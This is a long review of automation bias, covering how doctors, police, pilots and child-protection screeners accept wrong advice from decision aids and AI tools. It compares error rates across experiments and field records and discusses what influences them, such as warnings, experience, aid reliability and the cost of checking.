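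The totals also imply that the doctors received 92 wrong answers, including 44 on questions they had already got wrong. They made harmful changes after 17 of the 92, or 18%. Goddard's general practitioners made harmful changes after 17.3% of wrong advice and abandoned an estimated 34% of their right answers. The rates are strikingly close for two different kinds of aid more than a decade apart, although with so few errors this may be partly luck. Both groups gave their own answer before seeing the advice, which may have kept the rates down. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which physicians deferred more to a language model when they saw its recommendation first.

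The doctors abandoned their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases when they judged that at least one of the sources supported the chatbot's wrong answer, compared with 2 of 25 when they judged that none did. No source could have established a wrong answer. Chanda and colleagues think that many passages were on the right topic, such as the right disease or drug, but contained no evidence for the answer.

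Doctors may also have judged the sources more supportive because the chatbot had already persuaded them. They rated the sources after seeing its answer, and the researchers did not control which sources looked supportive, so the experiment can't show that the sources changed anyone's mind.

Either way, the doctors had done what an order to verify would normally require. Their check was weak because the same system had supplied both the answer and the evidence. The gauges in Skitka's study were independent of the aid, as was the drug reference in the prescribing experiment. Here the instructions barred doctors from consulting anything else, so their own knowledge was the only independent check.

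### Knowledge of the subject

That knowledge may protect doctors better than knowledge about AI. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 radiology residents, who are doctors training as specialists, on 15 written breast-imaging cases. Each case came with an estimate of the cancer risk that the researchers had generated with ChatGPT and made either right or badly wrong. The researchers told the residents to base their answers on the information in each case. The paper describes no warning about the estimates.

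Ten residents in their first three years of training recommended the right next step, such as a biopsy or routine screening, in 77.3% of cases with a correct estimate and 45.3% of cases with a wrong one. The other ten were in their fourth or fifth year and had completed a placement in breast imaging. Their accuracy barely changed, from 90.7% with a correct estimate to 89.3% with a wrong one.

The junior residents seem to have had some doubts about the wrong estimates but not enough knowledge to act on them. On a five-point scale, their median confidence was four in correct estimates and three in wrong ones. The senior residents' median confidence in the wrong estimates was one.

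The size of the advantage is uncertain because each group had only ten residents. Experience protected the radiologists in Dratsch's experiment much less, perhaps because they had to interpret an image, whereas the residents read a report that already described the findings in words. A senior resident who knew what those findings meant could see at once that the risk estimate didn't fit, particularly since the wrong estimates were at least 33 percentage points off.

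## Records from hospitals, police and child protection

Experimenters who plant wrong advice know how many people rejected it, but hospitals and police forces rarely do. A doctor or detective who dismisses a wrong suggestion usually leaves no record of it, while one who acts on it may leave a prescription or an arrest. Field records therefore tend to show the errors but not how many times the aid gave wrong advice. However, the consequences in these cases are real, and the people involved work under standing rules to check the aid rather than hearing a single briefing before a session.

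### Computer readings of heart tracings

Most modern machines that record an electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, also suggest a diagnosis. Hospitals often store the tracing with the computer's reading, so experts can later find the wrong readings, including those that doctors corrected at the time, and calculate an error rate.

Bogun, Anh and colleagues (2004), in *Misdiagnosis of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences*, retrieved 2,298 tracings from 1,085 patients. The computer had read all of them as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke. It was wrong on 442 of the tracings (19%), which came from 382 patients. The researchers then went through those patients' medical records:

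| What happened | Patients | Share of the 382 |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor who ordered the ECG did not correct the reading | 92 | 24% |
| Needless further tests | 90 | 24% |
| Inappropriate treatment, including drugs to control the rhythm or prevent clots | 39 | 10% |
| A final diagnosis of intermittent atrial fibrillation | 43 | 11% |

The commission error rate per patient was therefore 24%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 20% to 28%. Nearly all of the 92 patients had needless tests. This may be because accepting the diagnosis almost always leads to tests, or because uncorrected readings were easier to find when they had consequences, in which case the 24% is an underestimate.

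Family doctors in Sweden accepted a larger share of wrong readings. In *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter*, Lindow, Kron and colleagues (2019) checked every computer reading of atrial fibrillation or atrial flutter that 31 health centres recorded in the first half of 2016. Atrial flutter is a related rhythm that doctors treat with the same anti-clotting drugs. The computer was wrong for 89 of 988 patients, and the doctor's interpretation was on file for 77 of those 89. Doctors accepted the wrong reading in 36 of the 77 cases (47%), and it was corrected in the other 41. In nine cases they asked a cardiologist, who corrected the diagnosis every time. If those nine are among the 41 corrections, doctors deciding alone accepted 36 of 68 wrong readings (53%).

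Lindow and colleagues also cite a hospital study in which doctors corrected 85% of wrong readings, so the share accepted ranges from 15% to 47% across the three studies. To explain the gap between the lowest and highest figures, they point to the family doctors' more limited training in reading ECGs, and they note that some of the wrong readings were hard to spot. The software was wrong about 9% of the time in both of those studies, so its accuracy can't explain the gap.

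Even so, only about 4 in 100 of the Swedish patients whom the computer labelled with one of these rhythms ended up with an uncorrected mistake, compared with 8 in 100 in Bogun's study. The Swedish rate was lower because the computer was wrong far less often. A hospital choosing between better software and better-trained doctors would need to know both how often the software is wrong and how often doctors miss its errors.

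### How many of these mistakes the computer caused

Neither study can show what the doctors would have concluded without the computer. An experiment by Tsai, Fridsma and Gatti (2003), which Lindow and colleagues summarise, provides this baseline for a different group of doctors. Residents in internal medicine interpreted two equally difficult sets of tracings, one with the computer's readings and one without, and the experimenters randomised which set had them.

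| Tracings interpreted correctly | With the computer's reading | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Computer right | 68% | 53% |
| Computer wrong | 48% | 57% |

A wrong computer reading lowered the residents' accuracy by nine percentage points, far less than the 57 points that false drug alerts added to the medical students' error rate. The residents misread 43% of these tracings without the computer reading, so they had fewer correct answers to abandon. Some of the doctors in the hospital records would probably have misread the tracing without it too.

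The nine points may still understate the computer's influence. A resident who would have made one mistake alone may make the computer's mistake instead after seeing its reading. She counts as wrong either way, so the nine points don't include this change, even though only the computer's mistake might put a patient on an anti-clotting drug.

On these figures, a correct computer reading raises accuracy by 15 points and a wrong one lowers it by nine, so the computer helps on average if it is right more than about 38% of the time. The computer in Bogun's study was right on 81% of the tracings it labelled as atrial fibrillation. The calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious.

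Other experiments suggest that the effect depends heavily on the tracing. Lindow and colleagues describe a 1995 study with simulated cases in which the computer gave the wrong rhythm for two tracings. Only 24% of the primary care doctors corrected the first, and 10% corrected the second. A wrong reading can change treatment as well as diagnosis. In *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making* (2009), a study of 105 residents, a wrong reading raised from 10% to 30% the share who recommended a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart.

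Long experience may not help much. *Primary Care Physicians' Interpretation of Smartwatch ECGs in Atrial Fibrillation* tested 196 doctors on the kind of tracings that patients now bring in from their watches. When the automated reading was wrong, the odds of misreading atrial fibrillation were 32 times as high. A doctor who would otherwise misread 10% of such tracings would then misread 78%. Some of this increase probably reflects harder tracings. Neither years in practice nor confidence protected the doctors, but those who often saw such tracings had roughly half the odds of an error.

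### What doctors are told about the readings

Doctors have standing instructions to check a computer's reading of an ECG. *The Role of an ECG Interpretation Algorithm*, a page by the ECG equipment maker GE HealthCare, quotes a cardiology review that calls it "mandatory" for doctors to reread the tracing themselves. *The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation* reports that most authors want a physician to confirm the computer's reading, but it also cites some who would have doctors review only the tracings that the machine classified as abnormal. That would save time, but nobody would catch a serious abnormality that the machine had classified as normal.

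The doctors in the hospital records could fairly be counted as warned in this general sense, though nothing shows when any of them last heard the warning. The rule applies to everyone, so there is no unwarned group to compare them with. The 24% and 47% are rates among doctors whose job was to correct the computer.

### Face recognition and the "investigative lead"

Police face-recognition software compares a picture of a suspect with a database, often of mug shots, and returns the people who look most similar. Under many police policies, a match is only a lead. The St. Louis policy warns officers that results are "nonscientific" and "should not be used as the sole basis for any decision", according to The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025).

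The newspaper identified 75 departments that used the software, and 40 of them shared records of cases in which it had led to arrests. Only 23 departments' records were detailed enough to show whether officers had looked for other evidence. In 15 of those departments, officers had arrested people without any independent evidence connecting them to the crime, in most cases against the department's own policy.

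Fifteen of the 23 departments (65%) did this at least once, but that share is not a commission error rate. It also measures a failure to verify, and some of the people arrested may have been guilty. In Florence, Kentucky, for example, police made four such arrests, and one of those arrested pleaded guilty to theft.

The Washington Post had counted eight wrongful arrests involving facial recognition by January 2025, including Christopher Gatlin's. A detective investigating an assault on a security guard near St. Louis uploaded a still from a blurry video in which the attacker wore a hood and a surgical mask. The software's manual specified high-quality images, but the software still returned several names, one of them Gatlin's. Officers then showed photographs to the victim, who had a brain injury and remembered almost nothing. He first pointed to another man, and chose Gatlin only after an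 officer prompted him to imagine the men in a stocking cap.

Gatlin spent 16 months in jail, partly because he had cut off an ankle monitor while on release, and it took him more than two years to clear his name. When Gatlin's lawyer asked the detective in court whether he thought this was a reliable way to identify a suspect, the detective answered, "I do not." Like the airline pilots who shut down a healthy engine, the detective could state the right rule afterwards, but that doesn't prove he had it in mind at the time.

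In other cases the contradicting evidence was much stronger. Police in Woodbridge, New Jersey, arrested Nijeer Parks although DNA and fingerprints from the scene pointed to someone else. In one of the eight cases, the software correctly identified Jason Vernau as the man in a bank's video, but the bank had sent police a clip of the wrong customer. Police did not check the time of the transaction, which would have exposed the mistake. This was not a commission error in the sense used here, because the software's match was correct.

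### Why more cases do not make an error rate

The known total has since grown. ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance* lists at least thirteen people besides the woman whose case it describes, which makes fourteen or more. Several lawsuits in 2026 concern officers who allegedly relied on a match alone:

- A man named Dillon told police in Florida that he had been more than 300 miles away at the time of the crime. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) reports that the match was the key evidence they used against his alibi.
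- A Tennessee woman spent six months in jail over a case in Fargo, North Dakota. According to McConvey (2026), in *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*, her complaint alleges that police treated the match as sufficient grounds for arrest without corroborating it.
- Florence police arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 for cheque fraud, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank.

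Osorio alleges in his complaint that his arrest broke the department's policy of treating matches only as leads. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that a federal judge refused to dismiss the case in November 2026. The judge held that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The detective denies wrongdoing, and the court has not yet decided what happened.

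These cases don't show how often officers act on wrong matches. Fourteen wrongful arrests could be a tiny or a large share of the wrong matches police received, because nobody has counted the matches that officers looked into and rejected. The true number of wrongful arrests is also unknown, because police seldom disclose that they used the software and most states have no law that explicitly requires them to. An innocent person who accepted a plea deal might never be counted.

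Even with complete records, it would be hard to define one opportunity for error. A facial recognition search that returns ten candidates includes at least nine wrong ones, or ten if the culprit isn't in the database. If all ten are wrong, an officer who dismisses nine and arrests the tenth has rejected 90% of the wrong suggestions but arrested an innocent person. For this kind of aid, wrongful arrests per search would be a more useful figure than the share of wrong suggestions followed.

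There is also no baseline showing how often police make such mistakes without the software. Mistaken witness identifications contributed to 986 exonerations in the United States since 1989, more than a quarter of the total, and police could make that kind of mistake long before this software existed. Pressure to close a case may explain some of the arrests just as well as deference to a computer. Some experimental evidence suggests that the software itself has an effect. The Washington Post describes a 2012 study in which fingerprint examiners were more likely to declare a false match when the computer had put the print near the top of its list.

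### When the check is not independent

Officers in several of these cases did check the match, some by comparing the two photographs themselves and others by showing the suspect's picture to a witness. These checks were unlikely to expose the error. Software that searches hundreds of thousands of faces for the closest match will often find someone who really does look like the culprit, so a person comparing the faces is likely to make the same mistake. The psychologist Gary Wells told The Washington Post that police may in effect trick a witness this way.

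People trained to compare faces can still accept a wrong match. A trained image examiner for the state of Michigan picked Robert Williams out of hundreds of candidates and described in detail how his features matched those of a thief. Detroit police then wrongfully arrested Williams. The doctors made a similar mistake when they accepted a chatbot's wrong answer because its own sources seemed to support it. Detroit's settlement with Williams now requires officers to collect independent evidence before they seek a warrant, which is more specific than warning them that a facial recognition match is only a lead.

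### Call screeners with miscalculated risk scores

A child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provides a more encouraging case. Screeners there decide whether to investigate reports of possible neglect or abuse. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scored each call from 1 to 20, using records of the family's past contact with public services. If the score for the risk that a child would have to leave home was 18 or higher, the tool flagged the call for investigation, and a screener needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

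For more than a year, many of the scores were wrong because some database queries returned zero where the records contained other values. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with those the screeners had seen.

Screeners sent 66% of all flagged calls for investigation, but only 57% of wrongly flagged ones. De-Arteaga and colleagues take this as a sign that screeners could tell when the tool was wrong, but it is weak evidence. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022), a later analysis of the same episode, found only 41 wrongly flagged calls. If the 57% comes from about that many, its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 42% to 72%, so the difference could easily be chance.

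The 57% is also not a true commission error rate, because the score was only one reason to investigate. Something the caller said could justify a visit whatever the score. Screeners sent about 45% of all calls for investigation, so they would probably have investigated many of the wrongly flagged families anyway.

The later analysis gives a better estimate of the effect of a wrong flag. After allowing for the correct score, the type of allegation and the individual screener, the odds of an investigation were about 2.4 times as high when the tool wrongly showed a flag. This result was not statistically significant at the researchers' strict 1% threshold, but it would pass the usual 5% test (*p* = 0.02). Investigations that followed a wrong flag also seemed less likely to lead to services for the family or to reopen an earlier case. Some screeners or their supervisors probably deferred to flags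 that they should have overruled.

### Flags that should have appeared

The fault caused far more missing flags than false ones. In the counts that Fogliato and colleagues publish, 1,958 of the 2,849 calls that should have carried a flag (69%) did not. Screeners investigated these calls about as often as those correctly flagged. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, compared with about 30% of the rest. Their judgment was mostly sound, since more than half of the investigations in the first group led to services for the family, compared with 15% in the second.

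This is the opposite of what happened with mammograms, where readers often missed cancers that the software had left unmarked. The screeners had much better information than the mammogram readers. They heard the caller's account and could open the county records that the tool used, so they could see a family's correct history even if the tool had read it as blank. Many had also learned the job before the tool existed. New staff who had always worked with a score might do worse.

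The screeners apparently did this without knowing that the tool was faulty. The county discovered the problem only some time after introducing the tool, and the researchers suggest that staff might have noticed it if the display had shown the data behind each score. The researchers describe no warning that scores could be miscalculated, although the county did not expect staff to follow every score. The screeners' good results are therefore not evidence that a warning works.

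The fault, which neither the county nor the researchers could reproduce, depended partly on the family's circumstances. This dependence limits what the comparison can show. Calls with scores that were too low may have been alarming for reasons unrelated to the tool, so screeners could have investigated them without considering whether the score was right.

The screeners were also better at overruling scores that were too low than flags that were too high. A general preference for investigating when in doubt would produce that pattern. Fogliato and colleagues found the opposite among Maryland judges who received sentencing recommendations that people had miscalculated. The judges tended to follow mistakenly lenient recommendations for violent offences but to discount mistakenly harsh ones. A single error rate for either group would not show how much their responses depended on the direction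 of the mistake.

### What separated the three settings

| | Heart tracings | Face recognition | Child-welfare scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent information | The tracing itself, for a doctor able to read it | Alibis, bank records or fingerprints, which officers often had to seek out | The caller's account and the county's records, both at hand |
| Who bore the cost of an error | The patient | The person arrested | The child or the family |
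| When errors came to light | At follow-up, or when experts reread the tracing | Days to years after the arrest, if at all | During an investigation, but perhaps never for a child whom nobody visited |

The screeners could check the output most easily, and they seem to have handled wrong output best. The family doctors had the evidence in front of them but often lacked the skill to interpret it. The police had to go and get their evidence, though anyone could have understood it. These results suggest that access to usable information matters more than a standing rule to verify, but the three jobs differ in too many other ways for the comparison to establish this.

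In all three settings, someone other than the decision maker bore most of the consequences. Woodbridge and Detroit each paid $300,000 to settle a wrongful-arrest claim from a man who was jailed after his arrest. In the Osorio case, the judge also refused to shield the detective from personal liability at this stage, so the detective could bear some of the consequences. Students made fewer errors when they expected to account for their accuracy, but it is unknown whether the threat of a lawsuit years later would have a similar effect on police.

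A mistake does more damage when it is discovered late, and the person who made it loses a chance to learn from it. A defence lawyer cannot challenge a match that she doesn't know about. An attorney for the Innocence Project, quoted by The Daily Record (2026), says that officers who seek a warrant without mentioning the software are hiding the unreliable step in their investigation. In medicine, a wrong diagnosis can stay on file and influence later treatment. The Swedish family doctors wrongly started 12 patients on anti-clotting drugs. None had a major bleed, and later checks corrected five of the diagnoses, but the other seven errors apparently went unnoticed until the researchers reread the tracings.

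## What raises and lowers the error rate

The main studies of wrong advice differ in so many ways that their error rates can't be ranked directly. In the table below, an asterisk marks the studies that used experienced participants, explicitly warned them that the aid could be wrong, and reported an error rate per piece of wrong output.

| Study | Participants | Warning | Aid's reliability | Means of checking | What the rate counts | Rate |
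|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka, 1999 experiment | 40 students, new to the task | Aid fallible, gauges always right | 94% of directives right | A glance at a gauge or map | Wrong directives followed | 65% |
| Skitka, crew experiment | 144 students, alone or in pairs | The same, plus an order to check and a lesson for some | Six wrong directives | A glance at a gauge or map | Wrong directives followed | 64%; 43% with order and lesson |
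| Mosier and colleagues, 1998 | Airline pilots | Reminder of other fire indicators | One false fire alert | A glance at other indicators | False alert obeyed | At or near 100% |
| Manzey's group, life-support task | Engineering students, about four hours' training | Aid imperfect, check it | One wrong diagnosis in most sessions | Usually two to four clicks | First wrong diagnosis accepted, when rested | 20–74%; 5% after meeting an earlier one |
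| Kahn and colleagues | 236 officer cadets | Adviser "still undergoing testing" in some trials | About 50% | Own view of the aircraft | Switches to the AI's wrong answer, per piece of wrong advice | About 8% |
| Lyell and colleagues | 120 medical students near graduation | Alerts occasionally wrong, always check | 3 of 6 alerts right | One click to a drug reference | Safe medicine withheld after a false alert | 64%; 7% with no aid |
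| Goddard* | 26 general practitioners, 16 years on average | Some answers might be wrong | 14 of 20 right | Own knowledge only | Right answers abandoned, per piece of wrong advice | 17% |
| Alberdi and colleagues, 2004* | 20 mammogram film readers | Training on false prompts | 20 of 30 cancers unmarked | Own reading of the film | Healthy patients with false marks recalled | 8%; 13% with no aid |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 radiologists at three levels | None mentioned | 28 of 40 right | Own reading of the image | Wrong ratings after a wrong suggestion | 80% least experienced, 55% most |
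| Rosbach and colleagues | 28 pathology experts | None mentioned | Accurate on about half the images | Own reading of the image | Right estimates abandoned, per estimate | 7% |
| Chanda and colleagues | 46 dermatology physicians | None specific | 14 of 16 right | Sources the chatbot supplied | Right answers abandoned, per wrong answer | 18% |
| Qazi's first trial | 44 doctors | 20-hour AI course | 3 of 6 right | Case notes and references | Loss of accuracy over all six cases | 14 points |
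| Bogun and colleagues | Hospital doctors | Standing rule to reread | 81% right | The tracing itself | Patients whose wrong reading the doctor left uncorrected | 24% |
| Lindow and colleagues | Swedish family doctors | Standing rule to reread | 91% right | The tracing itself | Wrong readings accepted | 47% |

Only two small experiments tested professionals who had been warned that the aid could fail, and the aids were quite different. Any single error rate quoted for warned professionals is therefore based on either 26 general practitioners or 20 film readers. The airline pilots had a far higher error rate, but they are not counted here because nobody is known to have told them that the alert itself could be false.

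### Experience

The best evidence on how experience affects the error rate comes from comparisons within one experiment, because everyone sees the same aid and cases. The most experienced radiologists resisted wrong ratings better than beginners did, and senior radiology residents were hardly affected by wrong cancer-risk estimates that misled their juniors. Both of the more experienced groups had practised reading the kind of evidence that contradicted the aid.

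Length of service seems to matter less. It was not significantly related to how often Goddard's doctors abandoned correct answers, and it did not protect the doctors who read smartwatch tracings. Among pilots, experience may even increase errors. Jovchevski and colleagues point out that in the 1998 flight experiment, experienced pilots were more likely than inexperienced ones to miss events that the automation did not announce.

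Goddard's review found eight papers in which experience affected over-reliance. In these papers, people with less experience of the task generally made more errors. But in one study, people who knew the aid better monitored it less well. Experienced operators may therefore recognise mistakes more easily but check for them less often.

Rosbach's pathologists relied less on the AI if they had been confident when working alone, but more if they felt confident while its estimate was on the screen. Seeing a number close to their own may have reassured them. If so, a doctor's confidence after reading the advice doesn't show that she has judged independently.

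*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) examined 37 user studies of AI assistance. Even among studies in which the aid suggested one option for the person to accept or reject, researchers disagreed about whether experts in the subject show automation bias at all. The evidence on experience is correlational because researchers can't randomly assign people years of practice. It is fairly good on the effect of skill at reading information that contradicts the aid, but poor on the effect of seniority in general.

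### The kind of warning

The evidence on warnings is better designed because experimenters can assign them at random, although the groups were small. Compared with a general notice that the aid can fail, seeing it make one wrong diagnosis cut the error rate by the largest proportion. A lesson combined with an order to check the aid's advice also reduced the rate. The order alone had no clear effect, and neither did a constant prompt. Showing how confident the aid was in each case helped pilots and probably helped doctors.

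Telling people more about how an aid works has had inconsistent results. Goddard found one study in which people who understood the aid's reasoning relied on it more appropriately. But Romeo and Conti (2026), who reviewed work on newer AI systems in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, concluded that explanations may make a system more acceptable to its users but often do not make their decisions more accurate. They saw more promise in getting people to make an effort to verify the advice. Model cards, which describe a model's training data, known biases and intended use, serve as a long written warning. Ziadeh and Knoche report that they reduced automation bias in some research and made no difference in other research.

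Operators can also comply with a system even when they have seen for themselves that it is faulty. During the 2003 Iraq War, the US Army's Patriot missile system shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, investigators found that the operators had followed the system's threat classification even though they had noticed that some of its displays were wrong. As is usual with incident records, the case doesn't yield an error rate, because nobody counted the wrong classifications that operators rejected.

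### The aid's reliability

In 2007 the psychologists Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman published an experiment that varied how often an aid was right and what kind of help it gave. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) describes the task. Participants looked at a map of a simulated battlefield, identified the most dangerous enemy unit and chose a friendly unit to engage it. The aid was right either 80% or 60% of the time. The description doesn't mention any warning that the aid could fail.

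Accuracy fell from 89% when the advice was correct to 70% when it was wrong. Some of the wrong decisions may not have matched the aid's recommendation, so people followed at most 30% of the wrong advice, less than half the rate among Skitka's students.

The harm from wrong advice was greater with the 80% aid than with the 60% aid. Parasuraman and colleagues call this a paradox of decision aids: the rarer an aid's mistakes, the more likely people are to follow one uncritically. But the 80% aid gives only half as much wrong advice, so it does not necessarily lead to more errors by its users overall.

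Goddard's review supports the same pattern for monitoring, in that people overlook more failures when an aid is very reliable but not perfect. She also found evidence that people stay more vigilant when the aid's reliability varies during a session. Employers are unlikely to make an aid worse on purpose, but they could mix in test cases with known errors.

There is moderate evidence that operators follow wrong advice more often when an aid is more reliable, but it comes from aids much less reliable than most in actual use. Even the better aid in Rovira's experiment was wrong one time in five. Manzey's group found that a longer run of correct diagnoses had no clear effect, but their longest run was 20.

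### Recommendations and plain information

In Rovira's experiment, one version of the aid listed the possible pairings of enemy and friendly units with facts such as the distance between them. Of the other three versions, one ranked all the pairings by priority, one gave the top three, and one gave only the best choice.

Wrong output reduced accuracy in all three versions that ranked the options, but not in the version that gave only information. Even the version with the full list misled people, so ranking the options seems to have been enough to mislead them. In an earlier air-defence experiment by Crocoll and Coury (1990), imperfect advice similarly did more harm when the aid recommended an identification for a target than when it reported the target's status. The icing simulator experiment is the third with a result in this direction, which is more agreement than there is for most of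 the conditions here.

Manzey and colleagues found no difference between three versions of their aid, but all three gave a diagnosis and differed only in what the aid did afterwards.

Parasuraman and colleagues point out that a person with an information display still has to weigh the options and can see the raw data while doing so. They recommend automating information gathering and analysis as far as possible, but automating high-risk decisions only to a moderate level. Rovira's results support the advice about information better than the advice about decisions, because even the most modest form of decision support lowered accuracy when it was wrong.

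Information displays also have a drawback. When the aid was right, recommendations improved accuracy more than information did, and they shortened decisions. Suppose people with an information display scored 84% (an invented figure) whether the aid was right or wrong. Recommendations that produce 89% when right and 70% when wrong would then do better overall if the aid was right more than about 74% of the time. However, average accuracy is the wrong thing to maximise where a single mistake can kill someone.

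The position of the advice may also matter. Goddard cites a 2003 study by Berner and colleagues in which doctors were more likely to change their decisions when the advice was displayed prominently, including when it was wrong.

### Workload and time pressure

The evidence is mixed on whether people rely more on an aid when a task is more demanding. Lyell and Coiera concluded in their systematic review that automation bias appears to depend on the cognitive load of a decision, but their group's later prescribing experiment gave this little support, at least for false alerts. Goddard describes an experiment in which harder trials improved performance, perhaps because people inspected the data more closely.

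Results on time pressure also conflict. Pilots who had to decide quickly searched less thoroughly. Pathologists under a countdown gave the AI more weight but did not abandon correct answers more often. Rosbach and colleagues cite one earlier study in which time limits increased dependence on automation and another in which people relied on it less when time was critical. There is reasonable evidence that time pressure changes how people use an aid, but only weak evidence that it raises the commission error rate.

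Jovchevski and colleagues argue that an error is not automation bias if the operator had an unreasonable workload. They discuss reports that, during the Gaza war, Israeli analysts spent only a few seconds on some of the targets proposed by an AI system called Lavender. Jovchevski and colleagues say that if the analysts had no time to verify a target, the resulting deaths were due to wrongful use of the system. A warning would not have helped in that case, because the analysts could not have acted on it.

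### The cost of checking

Lyell and Coiera's review found automation bias in people who had only one task, typically a diagnosis in which the aid's answer was complicated to verify. This challenged the earlier view that the bias results mainly from divided attention. The pattern comes from comparing separate studies, so other differences between monitoring and diagnosis could also explain it.

In experiments, people check less when checking takes more time or effort, though the effect was slight among the students Manzey tested. An aid can also reduce checking when checking takes no more of either. Lyell, Coiera and Magrabi found that students spent a smaller share of their time reading drug information when the software gave alerts than when it gave none.

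The error rates in the table show little sign of depending on how much effort checking takes. People followed about 65% of the wrong advice both in Skitka's task, where a glance would have exposed the wrong directives, and in the prescribing task, where a click led to the answer. Making checks easier will probably get more people to do them, but people who check may still miss the mistake, like the students who opened every reading and still accepted the wrong diagnosis.

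### Answering before seeing the advice

In the studies where doctors answered first, they followed 17% and 18% of wrong advice, among the lowest rates in the table. These rates are low partly because the studies count only the right answers that people abandoned. Better evidence that the order matters comes from research in which physicians deferred more to a language model when they saw its recommendation first.

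A first answer seems to hold people back only partly. Psychologists measure this with the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves towards the advice as a share of the distance available:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

According to Rosbach and colleagues, people typically move about 30% of the way towards outside advice, but general practitioners using an AI to assess cancer risk moved about 54% of the way. A doctor who moved that far from her own estimate of 20% towards an AI's estimate of 60% would settle on about 42%. If her first estimate was right, her new one would be about 22 points too high.

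Moving halfway toward an adviser's answer is generally sensible if the adviser means well and has judged the case independently, so the usual 30% is too little. Asking people to commit to their own answer before seeing the advice could make them resist good advice as well as bad. A hospital would need to measure both effects before adopting the procedure.

### Where the 26% figure comes from

The most quoted number in this field is that wrong advice raises the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. Rosbach and colleagues credit it to Lyell and Coiera's 2017 review, but it comes from Goddard's systematic review, which she carried out for her thesis and published with two colleagues in 2012. The blog Nexus of Ethics, Psychology, Morality, Philosophy and Health Care (2026) gives the source correctly and puts the number of studies in the review at 74. The 26% rests on only four of them:

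| Study | Wrong decisions with wrong advice | Wrong decisions without the aid | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hillson, 1995, heart tracings | 55 of 63 (87%) | 40 of 57 (70%) | 1.24 |
| Tsai, 2003, heart tracings | 93 of 180 (52%) | 78 of 180 (43%) | 1.19 |
| Southern, 2009, heart tracings | 45 of 112 (40%) | 25 of 98 (26%) | 1.57 |
| Sowan, 2006, drug infusions | 38 of 72 (53%) | 29 of 72 (40%) | 1.31 |
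| Pooled | 231 of 427 (54%) | 172 of 407 (42%) | 1.26 |

The pooled ratio has a 95% confidence interval of 1.11 to 1.44, so wrong advice very probably increased errors in these experiments. It added about 12 wrong decisions per 100.

The 26% figure is not a reliable guide to other tasks, because a risk ratio cannot rise far when people are often wrong without the aid. In Hillson's study, which carries the most weight, 70% of unaided decisions were wrong, so the ratio could not have exceeded 1.43 even if every aided decision had been wrong. For the false drug alerts, the baseline error rate was 7% and the ratio was 8.7.

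Sowan's study is the least relevant to the question because it compared computerised drug orders with handwritten ones and measured how well nurses spotted errors in giving the drugs. Leaving it out lowers the pooled ratio only to about 1.25.

Goddard reports that negative consultations, in which users change a right answer to a wrong one, made up 6% to 11% of all cases in four other studies, including cases in which the system was helpful. In the 2005 study by Westbrook and colleagues, clinicians were right in 29% of cases before using the system and 50% afterwards. They went from right to wrong in 7% of cases, which means they abandoned about a quarter of their initial right answers. The 11% comes from a study in which doctors chose which electronic resources to consult, so some may have misread a sound source rather than followed wrong advice.

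The review appears to contain at least one mistake. It lists a commission error rate of 0% for the airline pilots in Mosier's flight experiment, but the later NASA review led by Mosier reports that every pilot shut down the engine.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, a broad survey of AI risks by a large group of experts, describes the conditions that seem to affect the bias but does not pool error rates into a newer estimate. Goddard's figure is still the one usually cited, though all four of its studies predate modern AI systems.

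### When not checking is rational

Neville Moray, a psychologist who studied how people supervise industrial plants, objected to treating missed failures as proof of carelessness. In papers from 2000 (with Toshiyuki Inagaki) and 2003, he argued that an operator with many instruments has to divide her attention, and that she does this best by checking a very reliable instrument only rarely, so she will miss some failures however well she does her job. To call her complacent, a researcher has to show that she checked less often than she should have.

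Moray was writing about monitoring, but the argument carries over to advice. Let *p* be the chance that the advice is wrong, *d* the chance that a check would catch the mistake, *L* the cost of acting on it and *c* the cost of checking. Checking pays when:

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Suppose that a check takes one minute and catches half of all mistakes, and that each mistake an operator acts on costs an hour to put right. For 100 pieces of advice, the costs are:

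| | Aid wrong 6 times in 100 | Aid wrong 2 times in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Check everything | 100 + 3 × 60 = 280 minutes | 100 + 1 × 60 = 160 minutes |
| Check nothing | 6 × 60 = 360 minutes | 2 × 60 = 120 minutes |
| Cheaper policy | Check everything | Check nothing |
| Commission error rate under that policy | 50% | 100% |
| Errors per 100 pieces of advice | 3 | 2 |

When the aid improves, the operator is right to stop checking. She makes fewer mistakes overall and saves time, even though her commission error rate (the share of wrong advice she follows) doubles. A high rate therefore doesn't prove that someone is using an aid badly, and some of the harm Rovira found with the more reliable aid may come from people sensibly checking less.

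Manzey's group provided the kind of evidence Moray had asked for by measuring each student's checks against a standard set in advance. Moray's objection doesn't apply to the errors of students who had made every necessary check, since they had already put in the effort of checking.

The reply is incomplete, however. The researchers' standard was the full set of readings needed to settle the diagnosis, and opening all of them may not have been worthwhile. A student who skipped one disobeyed an instruction but may still have made a reasonable choice.

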